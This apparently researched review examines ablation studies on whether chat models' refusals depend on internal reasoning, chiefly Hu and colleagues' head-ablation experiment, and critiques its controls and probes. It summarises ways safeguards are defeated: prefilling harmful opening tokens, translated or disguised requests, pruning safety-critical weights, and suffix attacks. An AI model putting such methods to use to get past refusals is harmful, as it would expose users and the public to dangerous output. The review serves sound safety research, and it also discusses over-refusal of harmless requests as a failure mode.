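# Switching off reasoning-critical neurons to test whether a language model's safety behaviour depends on its reasoning

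## The question and the parts of a model it concerns

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Chatbots are language models that developers have trained to hold a conversation and to decline some requests. For example, a chatbot asked for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house will usually reply that it cannot help. There are two broad explanations for this refusal. The model may work out that the instructions would help somebody commit a burglary and decline for that reason, or the request may resemble harmful requests in its training data closely enough to trigger a stock answer.

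Some researchers have tried to decide between the two accounts by switching off the parts of a model that seem to matter most for reasoning and checking whether it still refuses harmful requests. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They suspected that safety training teaches a model to detect superficial markers of harm and respond with a generic refusal, without understanding why the content is harmful.

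The answer matters because people can disguise harmful requests. If refusal depends on surface cues, a harmful request may get through when it is reworded, translated or put into a cipher. Hu and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer, on a benchmark covering 44 categories of harmful request and 20 ways of altering the wording. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, the rate was 3.4% on the plain requests. It averaged 3.0% with changes of writing style and 4.0% with persuasive framing, but translation into other languages raised it to 21.4%. Ciphers and other encodings lowered it to 0.9%, probably because a model of that size cannot read them. Even the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, scored only 0.3% on these encoded requests.

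Rewording hardly weakened this model's safety behaviour, which is some evidence against the view that the model only matches patterns. Translation did weaken it, but a model with a poor command of Tamil could fail to reason about harm in Tamil just as easily as it could fail to recognise a familiar phrase. Attack rates alone cannot show whether the model's safety behaviour depends on reasoning or on pattern matching, which is one reason to examine its internals.

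The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) links some over-refusal to the formulaic openings of refusals in the training data, which can make a model more sensitive to superficial wording. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested multimodal assistants, which process images or sound as well as text, and found that refusal and understanding did not always match. The model Baichuan refused a request about secretly recording another person, but classified the same request as harmless when its understanding was checked separately. Google's Gemini correctly identified the harm but still suggested places to hide the camera. Across all the models in the study, refusal was more common when the model had understood the request, at 50.2% compared with 24.4% when it had not.

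### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020). After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. A refusal therefore begins with a high probability for a word such as "I" or "Sorry".

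Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the list of numbers at each token as a channel through which the layers communicate. They call it the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. If x is the state of the stream before a layer, then the state after it is

x + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the feed-forward block).

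Since the layers only add to the stream, the stream at any point is the sum of the original token's numbers and everything that earlier layers have contributed. Information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. In principle, this makes switching off a part fairly clean, because doing so removes one term from the sum.

Different parts of the model produce the two terms in that formula. An attention head moves information between tokens by reading from the stream of one token and writing to the stream of another. The heads within a layer work independently and in parallel. Each head has its own tables of numbers, called weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens it reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. In a question about picking the lock on a neighbour's door, one head might carry information about "neighbour's" forward to the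 end of the sentence, where the model begins its reply.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately and consists of thousands of neurons. A neuron in the strict sense takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a simple non-linear function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the stream.

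Papers on safety often use "neuron" more loosely. Hu and colleagues use "reasoning-critical neurons" to mean whole attention heads, which they switch off by setting the query, key and value weights to zero. With its value weights at zero, a head has nothing to copy and adds nothing to the stream. For Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, a neuron is a single row or column of an attention weight matrix, a small piece of a head. Results about "neurons" in different papers may thus concern objects of quite different kinds and sizes. The neutral word for anything an experimenter switches off is "unit".

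### Safety training and refusal

A model trained only to continue text from the internet will answer most harmful requests. Developers change this with further training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers, including refusals. Preference-based methods train it on comparisons between better and worse answers. The two common preference-based methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization, the "DPO" in the title of the paper by Hu and colleagues.

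This training produces very uniform refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of the replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argued that the model's safety depends mostly on this opening, because safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens. They called this problem "shallow safety alignment". When they forced a base model without safety training to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Forcing safety-trained models to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 50%. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) qualifies this account. If the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn are inserted into the middle of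 a harmful answer, the model's internal state at that point clearly shows that it recognises the harm, and more clearly the further the answer has gone. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews studies that found a similar concentration inside the network, where about 50 attention heads mediate refusal in Llama models and, in one case, a single neuron is enough to bypass it. By late 2026, *ShallowDefend* (2026) treated shallowness as an established fact and built a defence on it by placing an explicit safety assessment in the first few token positions.

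Qi and colleagues use "shallow" to refer to a position in the output, whereas Hu and colleagues use "superficial" to mean that no reasoning lies behind the refusal. Alignment can be shallow without being superficial, because a model could reason its way to a refusal before it writes anything and then express the whole decision in its first three tokens.

A model might also do something between reasoning about harm and reacting to wording. It might have a real internal signal for harm and refuse whenever that signal is strong, with no further steps. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found roughly this in OLMo-3, an open model. The experiment copied parts of the model's internal state from one request to a matched one and measured how far the model's behaviour shifted as a result. Copying more of the model's representation of moral content shifted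 its moral judgments further, but shifted its refusals no further than copying a single direction for harm did. This causal test covers one model and 42 pairs of requests, and a consistency check on other model families gave mixed results. In Llama, refusal seemed to draw on moral content more broadly.

Reasoning models complicate the question because "reasoning" can refer to text they visibly write. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, describe them as models trained to generate a long reasoning trace before the final response, with special tokens marking where the trace begins and ends. Many developers hoped that models would use the trace to consider whether a request is harmful. But Ri and colleagues found that a simple classifier could largely predict whether the model would refuse from its internal state at the first token of the trace. Given one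 request that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 84 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. They acknowledge that an early decision is not necessarily thoughtless, since some requests are clear enough to settle at once. Ordinary chat models usually write no trace unless a user asks for one. If they reason about harm without a trace, they do so in the computation across their layers, which does not appear as text.

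### Switching a unit off

Ablation means disabling a unit to see what changes. The simplest way is to set the unit's output to zero and leave everything else alone, as *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) does with feed-forward neurons. Other methods have different side effects.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives signals from three units, whose outputs are 2, 1 and 0.5, and gives them weights of 0.6, −0.4 and 1. Its weighted sum is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3. Setting the first unit's output to zero lowers the sum to 0.1. If the neuron responds only to sums above 1, it stops responding, and whatever depended on it changes too. Setting the second unit's output to zero instead raises the sum to 1.7, because that unit's weight is negative, so ablation can strengthen a behaviour as well as weaken it.

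In practice, researchers disable dozens or thousands of units at once, and damage on that scale may hurt a model wherever it falls. If accuracy on reasoning problems drops by half after they disable a hundred carefully chosen heads, disabling any other hundred might have had the same effect. To check this, they run a random control, disabling the same number of units picked at random. Only the difference between the effects of the targeted and random damage is evidence about the chosen units in particular. The best controls also match the layers, because every later layer uses an early layer's output, so early damage can spread further. Zhang and colleagues matched both number and layers in *ACTR*.

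### The test and its possible results

With these pieces in place, the test itself is short.

1. Choose the units that matter most for reasoning, by scoring every candidate on reasoning tasks and taking the top of the list.
2. Disable them.
3. Confirm that reasoning falls. If the model solves problems as well as before, then either the units were not critical or others have made up for the loss, and the last step has nothing to explain.
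4. Measure refusal, by giving the damaged model harmful requests and counting how many it declines.

After the ablation, refusal can become less frequent, stay the same or become more frequent. It should become less frequent if it needs the reasoning that the ablation destroyed, and stay the same if it relies on separate parts of the model. Hu and colleagues committed in advance to interpreting stable safety performance as a sign of this separation. An increase would suggest that reasoning had been suppressing refusal, much as the second unit suppressed its neighbour in the arithmetic above.

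Published studies have reported all three outcomes. Hu and colleagues found that the share of safe answers barely changed in the chat models they tested. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, removed reasoning-related units from two reasoning models of the DeepSeek-R1 series and got fewer harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues, in *ACTR*, disabled units in two other reasoning models and got more harmful answers. All three studies judged whether the answers were harmful. This is nearly the same as counting refusals, but a nonsensical answer is harmless without being a refusal. The ACTR experiment also departs from the first step, because it disabled units that carry a written trace into the final answer rather than units that produce the reasoning.

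## Disabling reasoning heads in chat models: refusal stays

The result in which safety barely changed comes from a paper by Hu and colleagues at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They used four chat models: Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Mistral's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. None normally writes a reasoning trace, so any reasoning being tested is internal.

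### Choosing the heads

Hu and colleagues used probes to find the attention heads that matter for reasoning. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to see what information they carry. These probes were logistic regressions, which multiply each number in a head's output by a weight, add up the results and turn the total into a probability. Each head had its own probes, and their only input was the head's output at the last token of the text. A head in these models can use information only from the current token and earlier ones, so the last token is the only place where its output can reflect the whole text.

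The safety probe had to distinguish harmful requests from harmless questions. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and a second dataset, which is named BeaverTails in one paragraph of the paper's appendix and HXI-PHE in another. The harmless questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries.

The reasoning probe had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Hu and colleagues paired each question with either its correct answer or an incorrect one. For example, a text might ask where people usually keep milk and end with "refrigerator" or "garage". Both tasks had 500 examples of each class. For each task, they trained the probes on 70% of the examples and tested them on the remaining 300.

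In Llama-2-7B and Mistral, the safety probes were almost 100% accurate in every layer. The reasoning probes scored about 50%, no better than chance, throughout the first 11 layers and passed 60% only in later ones. The other two models showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues concluded that the safety task is much easier than the reasoning task. They also inferred that the first 11 layers analyse the question, which makes correct reasoning possible later on.

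For that reason they looked for reasoning-critical heads in the first 11 layers, and took the 10% with the highest accuracy on the reasoning probe. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this is about 35 of 352 heads. They set the query, key and value weights of these heads to zero, following the method in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

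### What changed and what did not

Hu and colleagues then retrained the probes on the damaged models. The accuracy of the reasoning probes fell to about 50% in the later layers too, while that of the safety probes stayed close to 100% in every layer.

Probes show what information is present in a model, but the model may not use that information when it answers. Hu and colleagues therefore had three of the models answer the questions and requests from the probing datasets. They checked the commonsense answers against the answer key and used Llama Guard 3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta, to classify the replies to the safety prompts as safe or unsafe.

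| Model | Reasoning accuracy, before → after | Safe replies, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.42% → 23.83% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.69% → 33.41% | 99.6% → 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.30% → 32.79% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

Reasoning accuracy fell by 15 to 19 percentage points. Llama-2-7B dropped almost to 20%, the score expected from guessing on CommonsenseQA's five-option questions, while the other two models kept some of their ability. Safety rates changed far less. All six are multiples of 0.2%, which fits a test with 500 harmful requests. If the test was that size, the number of safe replies changed by two for each Llama-2 model and by six for Llama-3.2-3B.

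Hu and colleagues concluded that "current safety alignment is largely superficial and does not depend on deep reasoning". They think this is why disguised requests get through. They were more guarded in a summary on the website of Capital One, the bank where several of them work, writing that the result "suggests" that current techniques "may" produce refusals without understanding.

The experiment has several strengths. Hu and colleagues decided in advance how to interpret the result, and they measured behaviour as well as probe accuracy. The behavioural result held in three models of different sizes. The safety figures are also precise enough to rule out a large effect on the requests they used, since two unsafe replies out of 500 would put the true rate for the damaged Llama-2-7B below about 1.5%. This model can therefore refuse openly harmful requests without the 35 heads.

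*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) used a different method, and its results are consistent with this finding. It located the individual neurons that matter most for various abilities. The neurons for safety overlapped considerably with those for helpfulness, while the neurons for reasoning were distinct.

The wider conclusion that the models' safety behaviour does not depend on reasoning also requires that the ablation removed the relevant kind of reasoning and that the safety test could have detected the effects of removing it.

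### How much of the selection was noise

Hu and colleagues ranked the heads by probe accuracy in the layers where the probes detected almost nothing. When all the scores are near 50%, some will be higher than others by chance.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. If a probe is only guessing, its expected accuracy is 50%, and with 300 test items the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 300) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points.

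In a normal distribution, the top tenth of values lies more than 1.28 standard errors above the mean. So even if no head in the first 11 layers carried any information about the right answer, the top tenth would still score above roughly

50 + 1.28 × 2.9 ≈ 53.7%.

The average score within this top tenth would be about 55%, and the single best of the 352 heads would probably reach 58% or so. It is as if 352 people each guessed the results of 300 coin tosses. The best 35 of them would get at least 161 or so right, and nobody would call them skilled. (The calculation treats the heads as independent. In fact all the probes faced the same test items, so the true threshold could be somewhat higher or lower.)

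Hu and colleagues describe the early layers as near chance and show the accuracies as a colour-coded map, without listing the scores of the chosen heads. If those scores were around 55%, chance alone could explain them. The chosen set could also be a mixture of slightly informative heads and heads that scored well by chance, because a head with a true accuracy of 53% would exceed the 53.7% threshold about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for a head at chance. Repeating the selection with fresh questions could test this. If the ranking were pure noise, only three or four of the 35 heads would be selected again.

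The rationale for using the early layers also has a problem. Hu and colleagues think these layers prepare for reasoning that happens later, which is plausible. A head might combine the words of a question, and later layers might be unable to answer without it. But such a head need not carry any sign of whether the answer is right, since the comparison has not yet taken place. The probe tests for that sign, so it is poorly suited to finding heads that do this preparation.

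Wei and colleagues had already tried using probe accuracy to select heads for safety. They trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat to separate harmful from harmless instructions, then removed between 10 and 300 of the highest-scoring heads. For the same loss of general ability, this was consistently less effective at breaking the model's safety than their main method, which removes weights that matter for safety but spares those that also matter for other tasks. They concluded that heads whose output predicts harmfulness well are not necessarily the heads that produce safe responses. The same could be true of heads whose output predicts correct answers.

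The ablation did have an effect. Probe accuracy in the later layers had been 60%, more than three standard errors above chance, and this above-chance accuracy disappeared. The models also got many more questions wrong. It is still unknown whether the chosen heads were responsible or whether switching off any 35 heads in the first 11 layers would have done the same.

A random control would resolve this, but neither the paper nor its appendices include one. Results from Wei and colleagues suggest that the omission matters. When they removed 10% of the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat at random, its average accuracy on six question-answering tasks fell from 0.58 to below 0.5, and its safety also declined noticeably. Hu and colleagues did much less damage, since the query, key and value weights of 35 heads make up less than 1% of the model, but they concentrated it in the early layers, which all later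 layers depend on.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, has a suitable control. The study ranked attention heads by two criteria and switched off the top k on each list, with k ranging from zero to half of all the heads in the model. For each k, it also switched off k random heads from outside both groups. It repeated the random draw five times and reported the average with a 95% confidence interval, so readers can see whether switching off the targeted heads does more damage than switching off random ones usually does.

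If disabling random early heads turned out to harm Hu and colleagues' models as much as disabling the reasoning heads, it would still be true that reasoning fell while refusal stayed. But the result might then mean only that general damage hurts a hard task sooner than an easy one.

### The requests were too easy

Before the ablation, the three models already gave safe replies to 97 to 100% of the harmful requests, so safety had little room to improve. Llama-2-7B started at 100% and could not improve at all. Llama-3.2-3B improved by 1.2 points out of a possible three, but on 500 requests a change of that size could easily be due to chance or to garbled replies that the classifier counted as safe.

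The bigger difficulty is that blunt requests may not require any reasoning. A model could refuse a request for bomb-building instructions just because it contains the word "bomb". If the same request is presented as a scene in a novel, where a retired engineer talks an apprentice through the contents of a suitcase, the model has to work out what the dialogue would enable a reader to do. It might well use reasoning only for the second request, in which case switching off its reasoning would remove that refusal and leave the first intact.

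Hu and colleagues did not test the damaged models on disguised requests. They could have used SorryBench, which they use elsewhere in the paper to measure attack success rates for plain, reworded and translated requests. The undamaged Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 7.5% of the plain requests, compared with 3% unsafe replies in the ablation experiment. The rate averaged 26.6% when the requests were in other languages. A change in either direction would have been visible with these prompts. This is the most important test missing from the paper, because its main aim is to explain vulnerability to disguised requests.

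Testing a chat model only with plain harmful requests can miss the loss of most of its resistance to attack. Wei and colleagues removed weights from Llama-2-13B-Chat that seemed to matter for safety and little else. Before the removal, attacks that append an optimised string of characters to a harmful request never succeeded. After they removed only 0.53% of the weights, these attacks succeeded 84% of the time, but the model still complied with just 13% of plain requests. Part of this gap may be because the plain requests came with the model's standard system prompt and the attacks did not.

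Hu and colleagues show Mistral's probe results before and after the ablation, but leave the model out of the table of behavioural results. It would have been an informative case too. It has the weakest safety training of the four models and complied with 66.59% of the plain SorryBench requests, so its refusal rate had room to rise or fall.

### Recognising harm is different from refusing

Mistral also shows why the safety probes reveal little about refusal. The probes separated harmful from harmless text almost perfectly in this model, yet it complied with two out of three harmful requests. The comparison is loose because the probing and compliance tests used different prompts. Still, if a probe can reach nearly 100% accuracy in a model that seldom refuses, then accuracy that stays near 100% after an ablation is not evidence that refusal has survived, and only the table of behaviour can support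 that claim.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also supports the distinction. It identified two directions in models' internal activations, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Adding to the activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction in the same way tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgment of whether the request was harmful. *HARC* (2026) builds on this separation with a training method that ties the two directions together, so that a model that detects harm is more likely to refuse.

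The probes of Hu and colleagues may not have detected harm. In the main text, they describe the safety probe as separating safe from unsafe answers, but in the appendix they describe comparing harmful requests with ordinary search queries. The harmful requests, from AdvBench, are largely commands, such as to write a tutorial on some crime, whereas people tend to ask a search engine for facts. A classifier could therefore tell the two apart by grammar and vocabulary.

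In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on several pairs of harmful and harmless datasets, drawn from sources including AdvBench, BeaverTails and Natural Questions. The probes scored above 98% on new examples from the same datasets, but a basic classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored above 95% on most of the pairs. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B trained on BeaverTails and a set of harmless instructions detected only 41.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

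In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on AdvBench still flagged almost 80% of these harmless sentences as harmful. When the researchers reworded the sentences to break up that structure, the probe correctly classified 96% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

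These findings undermine the comparison between the two tasks. Hu and colleagues took the near-perfect safety scores in the earliest layers as a sign that recognising harm is much easier than reasoning. But the two classes in their safety task came from different datasets with different styles, while those in the reasoning task shared the same kind of question and connecting phrase and differed only in the answer at the end. A fairer safety task would pair requests that differ only in whether they are harmful, such as how to get blood out of a carpet after a nosebleed and how to do it before the police arrive. That task might be just as hard for the probes as the commonsense questions.

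The models may still be able to recognise harm despite these results. The steering experiments suggest that they have a signal for it, and that the signal affects their judgments. The safety probes may have found something easier to detect than harm.

### One narrow kind of reasoning

CommonsenseQA tests whether a model knows how everyday things relate to each other. It is a defensible choice because recognising harm also requires everyday knowledge, such as what people might do with a copied key. It is probably more relevant here than arithmetic would be.

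But these questions seldom require many steps. Judging a disguised request might involve working out what the user is really asking for, who could get hurt and whether the answer would make a difference. A model could lose some everyday associations and still be able to draw such inferences. The larger Llama-2 model and Llama-3.2-3B still scored about 13 points above guessing, so they had lost only part of even the ability being tested. To support a claim about "deep reasoning", the experiment would need to show a loss on several kinds of reasoning problem, preferably including some about harm and consequences.

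### Training on written rationales

The ablation takes up a small part of the paper. Hu and colleagues decided that refusals lack reasoning, so they tried to supply it through training. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a rationale for each answer to 16,000 general instructions and 4,000 safety examples. Rationales for harmful requests explained what was harmful and why the model should refuse, while those for harmless requests explained why the request was safe and how to arrive at the answer. The models learned to write this reasoning before replying.

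They also developed alignment-weighted DPO, a variant of direct preference optimization that treats the reasoning and the final answer separately. A judge model scores the harmfulness of each part, and the part with the larger difference between the better and the worse response gets more weight:

weight of the reasoning = d(reasoning) / (d(reasoning) + d(answer)),

where d is the difference in harmfulness between the two responses. If the reasoning differs by 0.2 and the answer by 0.6, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.25 and the answer 0.75. The judge is a weak point. When Hu and colleagues reworded its instructions, the new scores for final answers correlated well with the old ones, at 0.91, but for the reasoning the correlation was only 0.58.

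The next table gives the average attack success rate across the plain and altered SorryBench requests. All the models started from base versions without safety training.

| Base model | Refusal examples | Refusal examples with rationales | Refusal examples, then ordinary DPO | Rationales, then weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.99% | 7.57% | 9.11% | 3.41% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.29% | 7.60% | 1.04% | 0.58% |
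| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.22% | 5.42% | 1.00% | 0.81% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.23% | 6.57% | 3.78% | 0.91% |

Adding rationales to the refusal examples helped every model. In Llama-2-7B, the average fell from 25.99% to 7.57%, with the largest drop on translated requests, from 50.3% to 7.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. This is good evidence that learning to explain refusals makes a model harder to fool, and it fits the view that ordinary refusal training is incomplete.

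It is weaker evidence about what the chat models in the ablation were doing. An ability can improve with practice even if it was there before. The rationales also put far more information about harm into the training data, all of it from a stronger model, and the benefit may come from that information. The third column of results matters here as well. Ordinary DPO used no rationales, yet in three of the four models it gave lower attack rates than fine-tuning with rationales did. Meta's own Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models in the ablation, averaged 5.51%, which is also better than the 7.57% that rationales achieved from the same base model. Explicit training in reasoning about harm is evidently one way to make a model resist disguised requests, and there are others. (A model that refuses too much would also do well on this benchmark, and the paper does not measure over-refusal.)

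General reasoning ability did not guarantee safety. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft reasoning model, had an average attack success rate of 47.20%, and 75% on plain requests. Two reasoning models from Alibaba did much better, at 9.31% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 5.26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. This wide range suggests that safety depends heavily on how developers trained each model for it. Hu and colleagues did not test the ordinary version of Phi-4, so we cannot tell from their results whether the reasoning training made Phi-4 less safe.

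*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) suggests one way reasoning could have affected refusal. A model has a fixed amount of attention to divide between the user's input and its own reasoning trace. The study found that as the trace grew, the share going to the input shrank, including the share going to any safety instructions at the start.

The Phi-4 result is compatible with the ablation result. If a model can reason well and still comply with three quarters of plain harmful requests, then reasoning ability is not enough for safety. Hu and colleagues had argued that it is not necessary either, but that is a separate claim, which the Phi-4 result does not support. Phi-4-Reasoning may be able to work out that a request is harmful but have had too little training to refuse it.

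An error analysis by Hu and colleagues also bears on whether a model's refusals depend on its rationales. In about 15% of their rationale-trained model's failures, the reasoning and the answer did not match. Either the reasoning was correct and the answer harmful, or the reasoning was wrong and the answer safe.

Hu and colleagues also tried to make a Llama-3.2-3B model with the full training skip its reasoning, by adding markers for the reasoning section to the end of the prompt. Its average attack success rate rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%. If the model did skip the reasoning, it hardly needed written reasoning to refuse. It may have learned to do the same reasoning internally, or the training may have given it better surface cues. Hu and colleagues ran the ablation only on the ordinary chat models. Repeating it on this model could help distinguish these explanations, because refusals that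 had come to depend on internal reasoning should weaken when the reasoning heads are disabled.

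## What a dissociation between reasoning and refusal can show

After Hu and colleagues disabled a tenth of the early attention heads, their chat models got many more commonsense questions wrong but still refused harmful requests. Concluding from this that refusal does not depend on reasoning takes several steps:

1. The ablation removed the reasoning that refusal would use.
2. Nothing else in the model made up for the loss.
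3. The safety measure would have registered a drop in refusal if there had been one.
4. The safety measure registered no drop.
5. So refusal does not depend on reasoning.

Step 4 comes from the experiment. Steps 1 to 3 are assumptions, and the conclusion may be wrong if any of them is false. The reasoning test was narrow, so it is unclear whether the ablation removed the relevant reasoning. The requests may also have been too obviously harmful for the safety measure to detect a loss.

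An ablation can show that refusal does not need reasoning, but the undamaged model may still use reasoning to refuse if something else compensates for its loss. Suppose a model works out that a request is dangerous and also reacts to the word "bomb", and either is enough to make it refuse. Disabling its reasoning would then change nothing. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003) gives the example of someone who injures their right hand and can still pick fruit with the left, but cannot write properly on a blackboard. An observer who saw only the fruit and the writing might wrongly conclude that fruit-picking never involved the right hand. In language models, other units sometimes offset the loss of a disabled one, which is called self-repair. Disguised requests would help here, because a request without the word "bomb" would not trigger that particular backup.

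Lin and Liu (2026) report in *Position* that papers on the inner workings of neural networks seldom set out such assumptions. They examined ten papers that make causal claims about networks. Six discussed some of the assumptions behind those claims, but none had a section on them. Two people then coded 30 papers and also found no such section. However, they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal a section in the main text, so the ten-paper review is better evidence even though it is smaller.

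Lin and Liu distinguish between showing that an intervention changed something and showing why that change reveals a particular mechanism. A lack of change is also hard to interpret. They point out that an ablation may have no effect because the network spreads the relevant information over many units. If a model's reasoning about harm is spread over hundreds of heads, disabling 35 of them might leave most of it in place. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one and say how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

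### Two routes from a unit to a refusal

Disabling the units could affect refusal by two routes. The first is through reasoning, which disabling the units is supposed to impair. This route exists only if refusal depends on reasoning, which is the question being tested. The second is direct, because the same units could help with refusal in a way that has nothing to do with reasoning. For example, a head that combines the words of a commonsense question might also carry the word "bomb" to the end of a request. If both routes exist, switching off the units affects refusal through both at once.

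The three published results bear on different arrows:

- Hu and colleagues found that reasoning fell and refusal stayed. The fall supports the arrow from units to reasoning, though only weakly without a random control. The stable refusals suggest that neither arrow into refusal matters much for blunt requests, unless the two effects cancelled out.
- Li and colleagues removed reasoning-related units and got fewer harmful answers. Reasoning may have been holding refusal down, or the units may have been doing so directly. The result alone does not show which.
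- Zhang and colleagues disabled units that carry a written trace into the final answer, and got more harmful answers. They were aiming at the arrow from reasoning to refusal itself. Their result suggests that this arrow supports refusal in their models, provided the units carried nothing else that refusal needs.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines direct and indirect effects in a way that would separate the two routes. Here, the indirect effect is the part of the damage's effect that passes through reasoning. Researchers would measure it by comparing the damaged model with the same damaged model after restoring its normal reasoning. The direct effect is the part that bypasses reasoning. They would measure it by comparing the damaged model with an undamaged model given the damaged model's reasoning.

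Suppose a model refuses 70% of a set of disguised requests both before and after an ablation. With its normal reasoning restored, the damaged model refuses 90%. The undamaged model refuses 50% when it has the damaged model's reasoning. Then

indirect effect = 70 − 90 = −20 points,

direct effect = 70 − 50 = +20 points.

Losing the reasoning made the model refuse less, but losing the neurons' other contribution made it refuse more, so the overall refusal rate did not change even though refusal depended heavily on reasoning. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation could easily make a real effect look small.

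Researchers could approximate this test in a reasoning model by pasting the undamaged model's trace into the damaged one. The chat models that Hu and colleagues used write no trace, so restoring their reasoning would require knowing which internal activations carry it, which is much of what the ablation was meant to reveal.

Geiger and colleagues also analyse ablation itself. Their theory, causal abstraction, specifies when a simple causal diagram is an accurate summary of a complicated network. The diagram for an ablation needs only three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the experimenter has disabled the units. The rule for the output is

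output = the degraded response, if the switch is on and the input is of a kind that the damage affects;

output = the network's normal response, otherwise.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the affected inputs would be commonsense questions, and refusals of harmful requests would fall under "otherwise". Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies try to establish whether a model uses a concept, but "do not characterize how that concept is used". This diagram has no box for reasoning, and adding one between the units and refusal is an interpretation that needs separate evidence.

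### Lessons from brain injuries

Neuropsychologists have argued over this kind of inference for decades, because they study the mind through patients who have lost some abilities and kept others. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the debate to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. In 1955, Teuber considered patients with damage to both temporal lobes, which makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If such a patient can still tell things apart by touch, the damage has impaired one ability and spared another, which is called a single dissociation. Teuber warned that this might only mean sight is more vulnerable to the damage than touch.

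The psychologist Tim Shallice later gave a simpler example, a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are just harder to read, so this pattern is not evidence that the brain has a separate system for them. Shallice called such a pattern a resource artefact. Another example comes from Karl Lashley's experiments on rats, which Davies quotes. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, wherever the damage was. Destroying as much as 50% did not affect its ability to run a simpler maze. A rat that had lost 30% of its cortex would therefore fail the complex maze but run the simple one, even though both habits drew on the whole cortex.

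Answering a commonsense question may be the complex maze here, and refusing to explain how to build a bomb the simple one.

### One shared resource

In a hypothetical model, reasoning and refusal both draw on a single resource spread evenly over many units. The model needs 70% of the resource to answer a typical reasoning question, but only 20% to refuse a blunt harmful request. If researchers disable half the units, the model fails the reasoning question but still refuses the request. Hu and colleagues found this same pattern, which the hypothetical model produces without having separate parts for the two abilities.

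The implication depends on what the resource is. If it is something general, such as the capacity to move information between tokens, the damaged model would be refusing without being able to reason. The conclusion that refusal does not depend on reasoning would then be right, even though the two abilities share all their units. If the resource is the ability to reason, the conclusion would be false, because the damaged model would still be reasoning its way to a refusal, using simpler reasoning than the test questions require.

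Varying the difficulty of both tasks can reveal a shared resource. Suppose some easy reasoning questions also need only 20% of the resource, and some disguised harmful requests need 70%.

| Task | Shared resource, half left | Separate systems, reasoning disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Hard reasoning question | Fails | Fails |
| Easy reasoning question | Succeeds | Fails |
| Disguised harmful request | Answers it | Refuses |
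| Blunt harmful request | Refuses | Refuses |

If reasoning and refusal share a resource, switching off neurons should impair the harder tasks most, whereas if they are separate systems, the losses should depend on the type of task. Hu and colleagues tested only hard reasoning questions and blunt harmful requests, for which both accounts predict the same result.

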